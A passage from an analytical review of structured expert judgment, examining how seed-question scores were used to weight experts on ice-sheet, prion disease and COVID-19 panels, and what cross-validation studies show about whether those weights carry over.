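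### Why the organisers kept eight experts

The cutoff that maximised the pool's combined score was 0.399, but it would have left only experts 3 and 14, who had both attended the Washington workshop, and no Europeans. A cutoff of 0.05 would have kept only one European. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 to get what they call robust representation from both workshops. This kept two Europeans, who together had 12% of the weight.

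Using eight experts instead of two barely lowered the combined score on the seed questions, from 0.49 to 0.48. The organisers also thought that any expert whose accuracy a conventional statistical test would not reject at the 1% level should have some weight. The organisers on La Réunion later made the same choice. But it is a compromise between choosing experts by seed score and including different nationalities. Where experts live should not matter if seed scores really identify the best judges of ice sheets, though nationality might bring in different schools of thought, which seed scores do not measure.

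Experts 3 and 14 still held more than half of the total weight. Their published weights add up to 58%, although Kurowicka and colleagues give their share as 52% in the text.

### How much the weights changed

The briefing note showed the experts how the weights might affect the results, using a pilot with experts from 2012, who had estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. The pilot is probably the 2012 ice panel in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, which had ten experts and eleven seed questions, although the pilot's results pool only nine experts.

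| Pool in the pilot | Mean (mm) | 5th percentile | 50th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, nine experts | 615 | 238 | 581 | 1,120 |
| Performance weights, two experts | 335 | 71 | 307 | 719 |
| The same two, with links between processes | 338 | 71 | 292 | 785 |

Performance weights nearly halved the mean and lowered the 95th percentile by 40 centimetres. A sea wall designed from the equal-weight median would have allowed for almost as much ice melt as one designed from the weighted pool's upper limit. The organisers called this the largest effect in the pilot, but did not discuss whether the seed questions were good enough to justify it.

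In 2018 the effect looks small at first. Most of the supplement compares the performance-weighted pool with an equal-weight pool of the same eight experts, and the two are very similar. But the seeds had already removed the other twelve. A separate table in the supplement includes all 20 experts with equal weights, which makes it possible to see the two steps. These are the means for 5 °C of warming by 2100, before the organisers added about 8 centimetres for ice loss continuing at the rate of 2000 to 2010:

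| Pool | Experts | Mean (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, everyone | 20 | 86 |
| Equal weights, accuracy above 0.01 | 8 | 63 |
| Performance weights, accuracy above 0.01 | 8 | 59 |
| Performance weights, optimal cutoff | 2 | 60 |

Excluding twelve experts lowered the mean by 23 centimetres, and weighting the remaining eight lowered it by only 4 more, so the pass mark mattered much more than the exact weights. The figures imply that the excluded experts' estimates averaged about 101 centimetres, compared with 63 for those who passed.

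Some of that gap may come from the misread question about discharge. The organisers describe correcting only the one expert with a strong weight, so the equal-weight pool may still include overstated figures from the other three. The rest of the gap, if real, has at least two possible explanations. People who are overconfident about measured quantities may also be too confident in dramatic forecasts, in which case the seed scores rightly reduced their weight. Or seeds about recent data may favour people who think the future will resemble that data, and who therefore expect less ice loss. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but sorting the seeds by subject would help to distinguish them. If the excluded experts did badly on snowfall and melting but well on the flow of Antarctic glaciers, for instance, there would be little reason to ignore their views on Antarctica.

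### The comparison with climate models

Bamber and colleagues again defend the weights by comparing them with the extra weight climate researchers give models that reproduce a relevant part of the past. They repeat the analogy in 2022, and Kurowicka and colleagues use it in 2024.

It is a reasonable starting point. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, whether it comes from a model or a person, so past performance is the only record available. Modellers have to decide which parts of the past are relevant, as do people choosing calibration questions for experts. For example, matching European temperatures doesn't show that a model can predict rainfall in India.

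However, the two kinds of score measure different things. A climate model scores well, and so earns more weight, when its output is close to the observation, whereas an expert scores well when the observations fall inside and outside the stated ranges about as often as those ranges imply. In their 2022 paper Bamber and colleagues describe the seeds as a test of how well experts characterise their own "(un)certainty in the system under study". A glaciologist who knew little about the seeds could score well by giving suitably wide ranges. Expert 3, who had the best accuracy, also had the lowest informativeness of all 20 experts. Judging one's own uncertainty well is perhaps the skill that matters most for a forecast with such large uncertainties.

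Models also use the same equations for the past and the future. If a model gets the past wrong because it handles ocean heat badly, its forecasts will probably be affected too. Experts don't necessarily use the same method for seed and target questions. The same person may answer a seed question by recalling a published figure, and a question about 2200 by imagining how an ice shelf might break up.

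Modellers can check whether the models that did well on the past make similar forecasts. If they do not, the past record has done little to narrow the range of possible futures. Kurowicka and colleagues' reanalysis allows a similar comparison between experts. For 5 °C of warming by 2100, expert 3's mean was 79 centimetres and expert 14's was 43. Among all eight weighted experts, the 95th percentile ran from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres. Two well-calibrated experts can still disagree, particularly if their ranges are wide. But the seed questions left a large disagreement at the top of the panel and gave no reason to prefer either side.

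Ice sheets are also an awkward case for the analogy because ice-sheet models have a poor record. Bamber and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which few models could reproduce recent observations, and the models disagreed even about whether Antarctica was raising or lowering sea level. The satellite record was also too short to show an ice sheet's slow natural swings, so a model or an expert could match it and still be wrong about why the ice was changing.

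### Judgments that no seed tested

The panel asked its experts how strongly extreme outcomes go together, which few other panels had done. Suppose that Greenland's glaciers discharge more ice than an expert's 95th percentile. If melt runoff is independent of discharge, the chance that runoff also exceeds its 95th percentile is 5%. If the same warm decades drive both, the chance might be 50% or more. The experts gave such probabilities for pairs of processes within each ice sheet, and for discharge from different ice sheets. Those who disliked giving numbers could choose verbal categories such as "weak positive".

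These answers barely change the middle of the forecast but raise its upper end substantially. When Kurowicka and colleagues treated the processes as independent, the panel's results for 5 °C of warming by 2100 gave a 95th percentile of 148 centimetres and a 1% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 2 metres to sea level. Including the experts' links between processes raised these figures to 165 centimetres and 4.8%.

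The weights, however, came only from the experts' quantiles for single quantities. Expert 14's views on whether extremes go together received 30% of the weight because expert 14 had done well at a different task. Hanea and Nane warn against assuming that experts who are good at estimating single quantities are also good at judging dependence, and there are signs that this panel found dependence difficult. Expert 27 judged that Greenland's snowfall and runoff were unrelated in general but strongly linked at the extremes, and that both were strongly linked with discharge. The analysts could not fit all of these answers at once. The expert had given a 70% probability that extreme runoff and extreme discharge would coincide, but the analysts' best model gave 47%. Experts with more practice might give more consistent answers, but those answers would still need testing.

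The organisers could, in principle, have written seed questions for this task by taking past records for many glaciers and asking how often a year in the top tenth for melting was also in the top tenth for discharge. They would have had to use the top tenth instead of the top twentieth because the records are short, and decades of sustained warming may link melting and discharge in ways that single years do not. Such a question would still have exposed any expert with a poor grasp of the task.

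### Dropping one seed at a time

To check whether any single seed question had distorted the result, Bamber and colleagues removed each of the sixteen in turn, rescored the experts on the other fifteen and recalculated the pool. The pool's accuracy, which was 0.63 with all sixteen questions, ranged from 0.29 to 0.66. They also used relative information to measure how far the pooled distributions moved. They conclude that the scores are "extremely robust" and that the shifts are very small compared with the differences between experts.

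That is correct for the seed questions. Removing a seed never moved the pool by more than 0.15, while the individual experts' distances from the equal-weight pool ranged from 0.40 to 2.34. The shifts were larger when the target questions were included. Removing seed 12, 13 or 15 moved the pool by 0.38, nearly as much as the distance between expert 3 and the equal-weight pool. The supplement does not give these shifts in centimetres of sea level.

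One seed could also decide whether an expert received any weight. Expert 10 scored 0.004, which corresponds to seven misses, and received none. Removing any one of those seven seeds would have raised the score to between 0.011 and 0.016, just above the cutoff. Expert 10's weight would still have been only about 2%, so the pool would hardly have changed.

A more basic limit is that the test can detect a single odd question but not a bias shared by all sixteen, because each run drops only one. Suppose that all sixteen concerned measurements from the past 20 years. Every run would then favour experts with a good sense of that period, and the pool would be stable whether or not those experts were good judges of the next 200 years.

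The organisers' comparison between the two workshops also cannot show how other seeds would have changed the results, because both groups answered the same ones. The median for 5 °C by 2100 was 48 centimetres using only American experts and an optimal cutoff, and 42 using only Europeans. This is decent evidence that the central result did not depend on who came to which meeting, though the 95th percentiles were further apart, at 157 and 198 centimetres.

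A more demanding test would remove seeds in groups. The analysts could score everyone only on seeds about snow and melting, then only on seeds about ice flow, and see whether the same eight experts passed each time. With sixteen seeds, the groups would be small and the scores noisy. Cooke and Goossens recommend ten seeds for a subfield. Using ten for each process would have made the comparison informative but would have lengthened the session.

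### The IPCC report of 2021 and later evidence

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left the 2018 panel's results out of its main sea-level projections and used them in a separate set labelled "low confidence", along with results from a computer model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. This set showed what might happen if poorly understood processes occurred, and the IPCC concluded that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. Bamber and colleagues regard their result, about a 10% chance of exceeding 2 metres with 5 °C of warming, as comparable to that high-end scenario. But the IPCC drew partly on the 2018 panel's answers, so the agreement does not independently confirm them.

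This seems a sensible use of the study because it gives planners the panel's view of the upper tail without implying that a probability from eight weighted experts is as well founded as the rest of the projections. But officials who read only the main projections will miss most of what the panel was for.

The ice-cliff model may also have influenced the experts. Bamber and colleagues think the panel's high estimates probably reflect recent research, including a 2016 study in which cliff collapse helped Antarctica add as much as 105 centimetres to sea level by 2100. In 2021 the same modellers reduced their upper estimate to 60 centimetres, and other researchers dispute whether the process matters for today's ice sheet. Any experts who raised their upper limits because of the earlier figure might give lower ones now. Seed questions about measured quantities could not have shown whether the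 experts were relying on one unconfirmed model, because every expert could have relied on it and still scored well.

The panel's earliest forecasts are for 2050, so none can be checked yet. The 90% range for the ice sheets in that year is 1 to 27 centimetres in the cooler scenario and 1 to 38 in the warmer one. These ranges overlap so much that even measurements made in 2050 will do little to show whether the experts with high seed scores were better at forecasting 2100.

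## New pathogens: prion disease and the first months of COVID-19

The answers to the ice-sheet panels' target questions are decades away, but an epidemic produces new figures every day. Organisers can therefore ask experts to forecast the outbreak itself and score them as the figures come in, or they can write seed questions beforehand from older knowledge, as the volcano and ice-sheet panels did. Two Canadian panels on prion disease and an English panel on COVID-19 in schools used prepared seed questions and the Classical Model. In the United States, disease modellers forecast the early COVID-19 epidemic week by week.

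### The prion panels of 2008 and 2009

Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold and slowly destroy the brain. In 1996 scientists first reported variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), which people are thought to catch by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease". A decade and a half later, only about 218 people were known to have had it. The greater worry was that an unknown number of others carried the infection without symptoms and could pass it on by giving blood. No validated test could quickly screen blood for the infection.

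*Expert judgement and re-elicitation for prion disease risk uncertainties* (Tyshenko, ElSaadany and colleagues, 2012) describes two one-day workshops in Ottawa that Willy Aspinall facilitated. Fourteen prion specialists took part in March 2008 and eleven in March 2009, including seven from the first workshop. Both groups answered the same seven target questions, with some changes of wording, and the second group answered 15 more. The workshops were much faster than the first British committee on mad cow disease, which needed nearly a year to agree on its conclusions.

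The organisers wrote 14 seed questions but did not publish them in the paper, which says only "data not shown". Readers therefore cannot tell whether the questions concerned vCJD, older prion diseases such as scrapie in sheep, or general medical statistics. The paper also does not explain why the organisers thought these questions were relevant.

Many of the same people ran a later panel on a prion disease of deer and elk. In *Using expert judgments to improve chronic wasting disease risk management in Canada*, Oraby, Tyshenko and colleagues (2016) scored 14 experts using ten seeds whose answers were in the published literature. The vCJD seeds may have had the same origin. If so, they were retrodictions, and specialists may have read some of the answers.

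The way the organisers reused the seeds in 2009 also weakened the test. After a discussion, the experts themselves discarded two of the 14. Organisers of the later volcano panels also dropped ambiguous seeds, but did not leave that decision to the experts being tested. Seven of the experts had already answered the questions a year earlier, and Tyshenko and colleagues do not say whether they had since learned the answers. The acknowledgements also list two of the paper's authors among the experts. Tyshenko and colleagues explain that anonymous answers made this possible, but do not say whether either author had seen the seeds beforehand.

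The paper gives no accuracy scores, but it does show how few experts had any weight: four of the 14 in 2008 and three of the 11 in 2009. These are the results for four of the seven targets:

| Target | Year | Equal weights: median (90% range) | Performance weights: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the UK population infected with vCJD | 2008 | 1 in 14,000 (1 in 857 to 1 in 550,000) | 1 in 164,000 (1 in 2,127 to 1 in 500,000) |
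| | 2009 | 1 in 4,980 (1 in 197 to 1 in 748,000) | 1 in 6,140 (1 in 1,040 to 1 in 591,000) |
| Months from infection until a person's blood can infect others | 2008 | 35 (0.2–338) | 107 (2–480) |
| | 2009 | 43 (3–552) | 38 (2–142) |
| How many times harder it is to infect a human than a cow | 2008 | 1,453 (2–150,000) | 4,923 (2–840,000) |
| | 2009 | 672 (1–480,000) | 1,420 (17–468,000) |
| Chance that another prion strain can infect humans | 2008 | 69% (0.007–100%) | 83% (1.7–99.7%) |
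| | 2009 | 64% (5–99.9%) | 98% (31–100%) |

In a population of about 61 million, the equal-weight median for 2008 corresponds to roughly 4,400 people carrying the infection, and the performance-weighted median to roughly 370. Only seven experts answered the question, and the lower figure came from two of them.

A year later the two pools nearly agreed, at about 12,000 and 10,000 people. Tyshenko and colleagues think the experts were reacting to news from a month before the second workshop. A man with haemophilia, who had received blood products, had died of other causes, and doctors had found signs of vCJD in his spleen. But the whole panel had access to the news, and the equal-weight median moved less than threefold while the performance-weighted median moved 27-fold. The performance-weighted median also moved more on the other three targets in the table. When two to four experts hold all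 the weight, changing which experts those are can easily swing the result.

Some experts may have inverted the ratio in another target question, a problem that no seed score could have fixed. In 2008 the organisers asked for the ratio of that year's new vCJD infections to those in 1996. The performance-weighted median was 6.25, which Tyshenko and colleagues interpret as a sixfold rise. Their table, however, labels the quantity "ratio 1996 to 2008", which would make it a sixfold fall. A fall seems more plausible, since they put the peak of exposure to infected beef between 1988 and 1992. The equal-weight median was 59, with an upper limit of 4 million, so performance weighting greatly narrowed the range. Tyshenko and colleagues call these responses "particularly informative", but a narrow range is of little use if the experts were answering different questions.

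Oraby and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring performance weights on the deer panel: most of the equal-weight results were not very informative. This is a weak argument when the evidence is thin, because a range from nearly 0% to 100%, though frustrating, may fairly describe what the field knows.

### Teachers as experts on COVID-19

England closed its primary schools on 23 March 2020. On 11 May the government announced that some year groups would return on 1 June. Epidemiologists needed to know how many people a child meets at school each day, but they had little data on young children. Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021) asked teachers this question for *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*.

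Nobody had long experience of COVID-19, so the panel relied on head teachers, who had years of experience of how children behave in classrooms and playgrounds. The organisers asked them how many contacts pupils and staff had on a normal day and how many they had under the new rules, without asking anyone to judge how easily the virus spreads. A contact was defined as a conversation within one metre that lasted at least five minutes.

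Thirty-four volunteers from a schools network run by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, answered the first questionnaire. Most were heads or deputy heads. Twenty-seven completed the seed questions. The organisers could not hold a workshop, so they held a video briefing, which 17 of the teachers attended, and ran the rest of the exercise by email. Nobody could supervise the answers, as was also the case in the video exercise on La Réunion the following year. Two of the six teachers interviewed later said they had consulted colleagues about contacts.

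There were only seven seed questions, and their wording is in an online supplement. The paper itself says only that they came from the experts' own subject and that the answers became known afterwards, and it gives no further reason for choosing them. They were presumably about schools rather than the virus.

Seven questions are too few to rank 27 people reliably. Accuracy scores ranged from about four in a billion to 0.18, and two teachers tied for the highest. Their score implies that, for each of them, two of the seven true values fell outside the 90% ranges, both on the same side. Another teacher's ranges contained all seven true values, but that teacher scored only 0.14 because six of the seven values lay on the same side of the medians.

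Sparks and colleagues say the teachers performed comparably to many other expert groups, and note that fewer teachers had extremely low scores than medical experts on a panel of the same size. But only three of the 27 teachers (11%) scored above 0.05, compared with 26% of experts on 49 panels since 2006, even though overconfident experts are more likely to exceed that score when there are few seed questions.

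Every teacher had some weight, but these three had about 62% of the total in the published table. The weighted pool scored 0.53, better than any individual. The main text gives no equal-weight results, so readers cannot tell from it how much the weights changed the estimates.

The teachers estimated that average daily contacts had fallen by 53% to 64% across two groups of children and two of staff. For younger children, they estimated 15 contacts on a normal day, close to the average of 14.8 that an earlier survey had found for children aged five to nine. A later simulation of infection in classrooms, *Alternative COVID-19 mitigation measures in school classrooms*, used the teachers' estimates.

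The organisers also asked the teachers to forecast how many pupils and staff would return, and received the answers by 27 May. The pooled median for pupils on 1 June was 34.5%, and the national figure was 34.4%. Sparks and colleagues take this match as a sign that the teachers could forecast well. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teachers appear to have been forecasting for their own schools, where 40.1% of pupils returned. For 15 June the pooled median was 47.8%, but national attendance was still about a third and only approached the forecast in early July. Some teachers had also surveyed parents beforehand, so their forecasts were partly based on data.

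Still, these forecasts were close in subject to the targets, and the first answers were known within a week. It is unclear from the main text whether any of the forecasts were among the seven seeds. A forecast for an expert's own school would not work as a seed, because the Classical Model requires one true answer for the whole panel, such as national attendance.

The project was quick by academic standards but too slow for the June reopening. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of studies on Cooke's website, includes a first public version from August 2020. The summer term was over by then, but the results could still inform plans for September.

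### Thirteen surveys of disease modellers

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys of American modellers. The first went out on 17 February 2020, when the United States had only a few known cases. The organisers invited 72 people who built or interpreted models of infectious disease. Forty-one took part in at least one survey, with 15 to 22 answering each time. Respondents had Monday and Tuesday to reply, and the organisers sent the pooled results to state and federal health agencies every week.

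The surveys contained 73 questions, of which 48 had answers that somebody could eventually measure. How long the answers took varied greatly:

| Question | When the answer arrived |
|---|---|
| Reported US cases by the end of the week | Within a week |
| Average daily cases in one state if it did, or did not, loosen restrictions | 3–5 weeks |
| US deaths by the end of 2020 | 8–9 months |
| Share of all infections that tests had detected | Never exactly |

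The modellers' estimates of weekly case counts were poor at first and then improved. The pool's median was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys. In the other nine, the average difference was only 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average. From 9 March the organisers gave the modellers feedback, which may have helped, but the epidemic was also becoming easier to follow.

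All 13 of the pool's 90% ranges contained the reported number of cases. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide, but the result is only weak evidence of that. If the 13 forecasts were independent, a perfectly calibrated pool would have a 25% chance of the same result.

The ranges were not too wide in mid-March. The survey of 16 March gave an 80% range of about 7,000 to 24,000 cases by 22 March, but the count reached 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061, above the highest estimate of 15 of the 18 modellers. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports these figures. They are consistent with the perfect record of the 90% ranges, which are wider and did not include the forecast for 29 March.

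The long-range forecast of deaths was more useful. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 people had died in the United States, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. The actual number was about 337,000. The pool's medians in five surveys ran from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, all too low, but every range included the actual number. Some of the ranges were very wide, including one that extended to 1.7 million deaths.

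### The pool, the individuals and the unskilled forecaster

McAndrew and Reich scored each forecast by the probability it had given to what actually happened. They compared this with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster". For questions about numbers, this forecaster usually spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert had proposed. If x is the outcome, p the probability from the expert or pool and u the probability from the unskilled forecaster, then

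$$\text{relative skill}=\frac{p(x)}{u(x)}-1$$

If the experts' answers run from 1,000 to 11,000 cases, the unskilled forecaster gives each number in that range a chance of about 1 in 10,000. An expert who gave the true number a chance of 3 in 10,000 has a relative skill of 2, and an expert who gave it no chance has a relative skill of −1.

On the weekly case counts, the typical modeller did worse than the unskilled forecaster in each of the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. On deaths, the typical modeller did better all five times. The unskilled forecaster is a benchmark that takes its outer limits from the experts, so it uses some of their knowledge. When most experts gave low estimates and one gave a high one, the benchmark weighted the high estimate as heavily as the others, which worked better in early March than following the majority.

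The pool ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank was better than that of every expert who had completed at least ten surveys. However, much of this advantage comes from averaging the experts' probabilities. If five experts assign probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 60% to the outcome that occurs, the pool's probability is 15%, which beats four of them. A few good forecasts will often raise the average above most of the individual forecasts, but never above the best one. Pooling is still sensible when nobody knows in advance who the best expert will be.

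McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to people whose past forecasts were more accurate. This did not significantly improve the forecasts, because the same people did not do well from one survey to the next, so the published results use equal weights.

It does not show that the modellers were equally good. Each had answered only a few questions with known outcomes, so luck played a large part in the scores. The question format also changed several times, from a smallest, most likely and largest value to probabilities for set intervals, and on some questions to percentiles. Unlike the Classical Model's scoring rule, the one used here judged each forecast separately. A longer series in a single format might have revealed consistent differences between the modellers, but officials did not have time for one.

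### Experts and the public in Britain

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 140 British experts, recruited through social media, and compared them with 2,086 laypeople. Statisticians were the most common among the experts, followed by mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone answered four questions about the pandemic up to the end of 2020, and for each gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If a group is well calibrated, about 25% of its ranges should miss the true answer.

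| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Experts whose range missed | Laypeople whose range missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 58% | 90% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 43% | 80% |

The experts' ranges were far too narrow. On average they contained 1.8 of the four outcomes, when they should have contained three. Expertise clearly helped, though, since even laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test missed far more often. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found much the same pattern, with healthcare workers more accurate than other people but still wrong about the scale of the pandemic.

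The study is better evidence about the whole group than about any one expert. Four questions would be a poor basis for weighting individual experts, and these four overlapped. Recchia and colleagues had no direct count of infections, so they divided the number of deaths by an estimated death rate. That rate was also the answer to another question, so one error could count more than once. Participants also gave a single best guess before giving a range, which tends to make ranges too narrow.

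Skills other than subject knowledge may also matter. Recchia and colleagues cite evidence that practised amateurs on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did better than disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19. In early May 2020, though, the amateurs' median forecast for American deaths from the disease that year was 197,000, while the median from McAndrew and Reich's modellers was 256,000. Both were too low, but the modellers were closer.

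### Speed against closeness

Questions about the outbreak would make excellent seeds if officials could wait for the answers. On 9 March 2020, when McAndrew and Reich first gave the modellers feedback, only three weekly case counts had come in. Two days later the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The tenth count, which would have given the modellers as many seeds as Classical Model panels often use, arrived on 26 April. The next day the survey asked what would happen if Georgia continued to lift its restrictions. Scores based on the outbreak would have come too late for decisions about closures, and only just in time for decisions about reopening.

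Organisers could get answers sooner by asking about ten states in one week instead of one country over ten weeks. But the Classical Model assumes that seeds are independent, and a sudden increase in testing would raise the count in most states at once. Weekly national counts have a milder form of the same problem, as the modellers' four low forecasts in a row suggest.

Fast questions are also not always as close to the targets as they seem. The number of reported cases next Sunday depends on both the virus and how many people laboratories can test. The modellers' pooled medians implied that tests had found between 6% and 16% of all infections, which agreed with computer models of the time. Three of the four estimates that other researchers made a year later were much lower, and some suggested that the share may have been as low as 0.1%. An expert who forecast reported cases perfectly could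 still have overestimated this share. The true number of infections was more important, but no weekly question could test experts' estimates of it.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews other studies, in which groups of human forecasters in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom tended to do better than computer models on COVID-19 cases but worse than the combined models on deaths. This may only be because deaths follow cases after a delay, which makes them easier to model. Even so, organisers should be careful about using scores on cases to weight forecasts of deaths.

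The questions that matter most to officials can be the hardest to score. The modellers' pooled forecast for Georgia was 1,044 cases a day in mid-May if the state continued to loosen restrictions and 487 if it did not. McAndrew and Reich judged the lower forecast to be the relevant one, with an error of 18%, because the governor had extended a stay-at-home order for people at high risk. But Georgia had already begun to reopen, and the order did not cover everyone else. If that counts as loosening, the higher forecast was the relevant one, with an error of 75%. In either case, the forecast for the policy that the state did not follow cannot be scored.

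Prepared seeds avoid the delay, but past epidemics can be misleading. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, which found that only 37% of predictions fell within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Forecasters mostly expected the outbreak to be worse than it was. Seeds based on it would have favoured experts who gave low numbers, but low numbers were wrong in early 2020. They would also have exposed experts whose ranges were too narrow, a fault in both epidemics. Prepared seeds are therefore probably better at identifying overconfidence than at showing who understands a new disease.

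This suggests using them mainly at the start, to reduce the weight of wildly overconfident experts while keeping the other weights fairly even. As the outbreak produces answers, organisers could include them in the scoring and show officials how the result changes. The fast questions would need to keep the same format from the first week, and should cover hospital admissions and deaths as well as cases.

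None of these studies reports both kinds of score for the same experts. But McAndrew and Reich have published the individual answers from their surveys. Anyone could use them to check whether the modellers who best predicted weekly cases in March and April also came closest on deaths at the end of the year.

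## Whether scores on seed questions carry over to unanswerable ones

The panels that weighted experts all assumed that people who judged their uncertainty well on the seed questions would also do so on the target questions, but they could not check this. Since 2008 researchers have tested parts of this assumption on data from dozens of panels. They have learned a good deal about whether scores carry over from one seed question to another, but much less about whether they carry over to target questions.

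### The argument for testing

According to Cooke and Goossens, expert panels are useful when a field has theories and measurements but nobody can measure the quantity of interest. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and the wishes of a god, about which there is no science. A field that suits a panel can supply seed questions, whose answers are known. The decision maker then has to choose whether an expert whose ranges were far too narrow on those questions should have as much influence as one whose ranges were accurate and informative. An organiser who asks no seed questions has in effect decided to give both experts equal influence, without checking how well either performs.

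Aspinall, Bamber and Cooke argue much the same about their ice-sheet panels, where the seed questions tested how well experts judged uncertainty rather than whether they knew the future.

This argument can support two claims. The first is that experts need a good score on the seed questions to be trusted on the target questions. If half the true answers in an expert's own field fall outside the expert's 90% ranges, there is little reason to rely on that expert's 90% range for the collapse of an ice sheet. The second is that a good score is enough to earn that trust. The first claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only that the seed questions were a fair test.

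Even seed questions on the right subject can fail. Cooke and Goossens describe an early panel that had to forecast the amount of debris in orbit over the next ten years. The seeds were the numbers of tracked pieces that entered orbit in individual years between 1961 and 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers went up and down almost at random, so a low score was weak evidence against any expert. Cooke and Goossens call this choice of seeds unsuccessful.

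Another of their panels shows why a good score may not be enough. At each day's close, traders estimated where the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next morning. Their ranges were excellent, but their predictions were no better than a historical average. Someone who knows how much prices usually move overnight can give good ranges as long as the future resembles the past, but people convene panels on unprecedented hazards because they fear it won't.

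Some organisers can choose seed questions that are fairly close to the target questions. A Dutch panel on flood defences had to judge the ratio of predicted to measured water levels when the water was more than 3.5 metres above a baseline. Its seed questions were about the same ratio at about 2 metres above the baseline. The experts still had to decide whether the model's errors would change in a more extreme flood, but they were judging the same quantity in the same rivers. A panel on the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet has no comparable smaller event to use for its seed questions.

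Cooke and Goossens accept that if nobody can find relevant seed questions, the analyst should settle for a survey of expert opinion or a balance between interested parties. They therefore disagree with critics mostly about how often relevant seed questions exist and how to tell when they do.

### The Delft database

By 2006 Cooke's group at Delft had data from 45 panels with seed questions. Cooke and Goossens report that the performance-weighted pool scored higher than both the equal-weight pool and the best expert in 27 of them. In another 15, the performance-weighted pool gave all its weight to the best expert. The equal-weight pool came first once, and the best expert beat both pools twice. These results overstate the advantage of performance weights, because the group used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the pools.

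One panel's organisers could also check its answers to separate target questions. Five specialists at a Dutch property investment firm estimated 16 seeds, the prime office rents in four cities in each of four quarters. The targets were rents on the firm's own properties, 15 of which were known a year later. The performance-weighted pool consisted of a single portfolio manager. It scored 0.33 for accuracy on the seeds, and the equal-weight pool scored 0.06. With the 15 targets included, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005.

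This is the kind of evidence that defenders of seed questions need, and it supports them. But it comes from one panel, whose seeds and targets were rents in the same country at about the same time. The gap between the pools on the seeds is also less impressive than it looks. The equal-weight pool's 90% ranges contained all 16 true values, and its medians were slightly closer to them than the manager's were. The equal-weight pool scored badly because 12 of the 16 values fell below its medians, which one slow year in the Dutch office market could mostly explain.

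### Testing the weights on held-out seeds

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that performance weights should predict answers that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the others and scored the experts' combined answer on the question he had removed. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that performance weights beat equal weights on 9 of his 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that often about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng repeated the test on 28 panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but later found no significant advantage on 40 panels.

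Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss of a coin, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave to the results, both experts count equally and the pool gives heads 50%. Now remove one tail. The expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pool's probability for the missing tail falls to

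$$0.8\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.8=0.32$$

The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over all ten tosses, the pool's likelihood is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about a hundredth, of the likelihood under equal weights.

The bias is real, but correcting it does not rescue performance weights in this example. Suppose instead that the tenth toss is a new toss of a fair coin, after nine that split five to four. The pool gives one side 0.68 and the other 0.32, and either is equally likely to come up. Over ten such tosses its likelihood would typically be

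$$\left(\frac{0.68\times 0.32}{0.5^2}\right)^5\approx 0.5$$

of the equal-weight pool's. Clemen's method greatly exaggerates the loss. There is still a loss, because the two experts are equally wrong and a single toss decides which of them dominates.

Later studies held out more seeds at once. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) divided the seeds from each of 62 panels in every possible way into a training set, which determined the weights, and a test set. Performance weights did better on 45 of the 62 panels. Colson and Cooke corrected minor errors in the code and applied it to 33 newer panels. They concentrated on divisions with 80% of the seeds in the training set, because weights based on fewer seeds are unstable. Performance weights had the higher combined score on 26 panels, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi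 (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the count to 42 of 49 panels.

This is strong evidence that performance on some seeds carries over to others. However, the combined score multiplies accuracy by informativeness, and performance weights did better than equal weights only on informativeness. Across the 49 panels, performance weights had an average accuracy of 0.43 on the held-out seeds, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. On Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, performance weights produced distributions about twice as informative as equal weights did.

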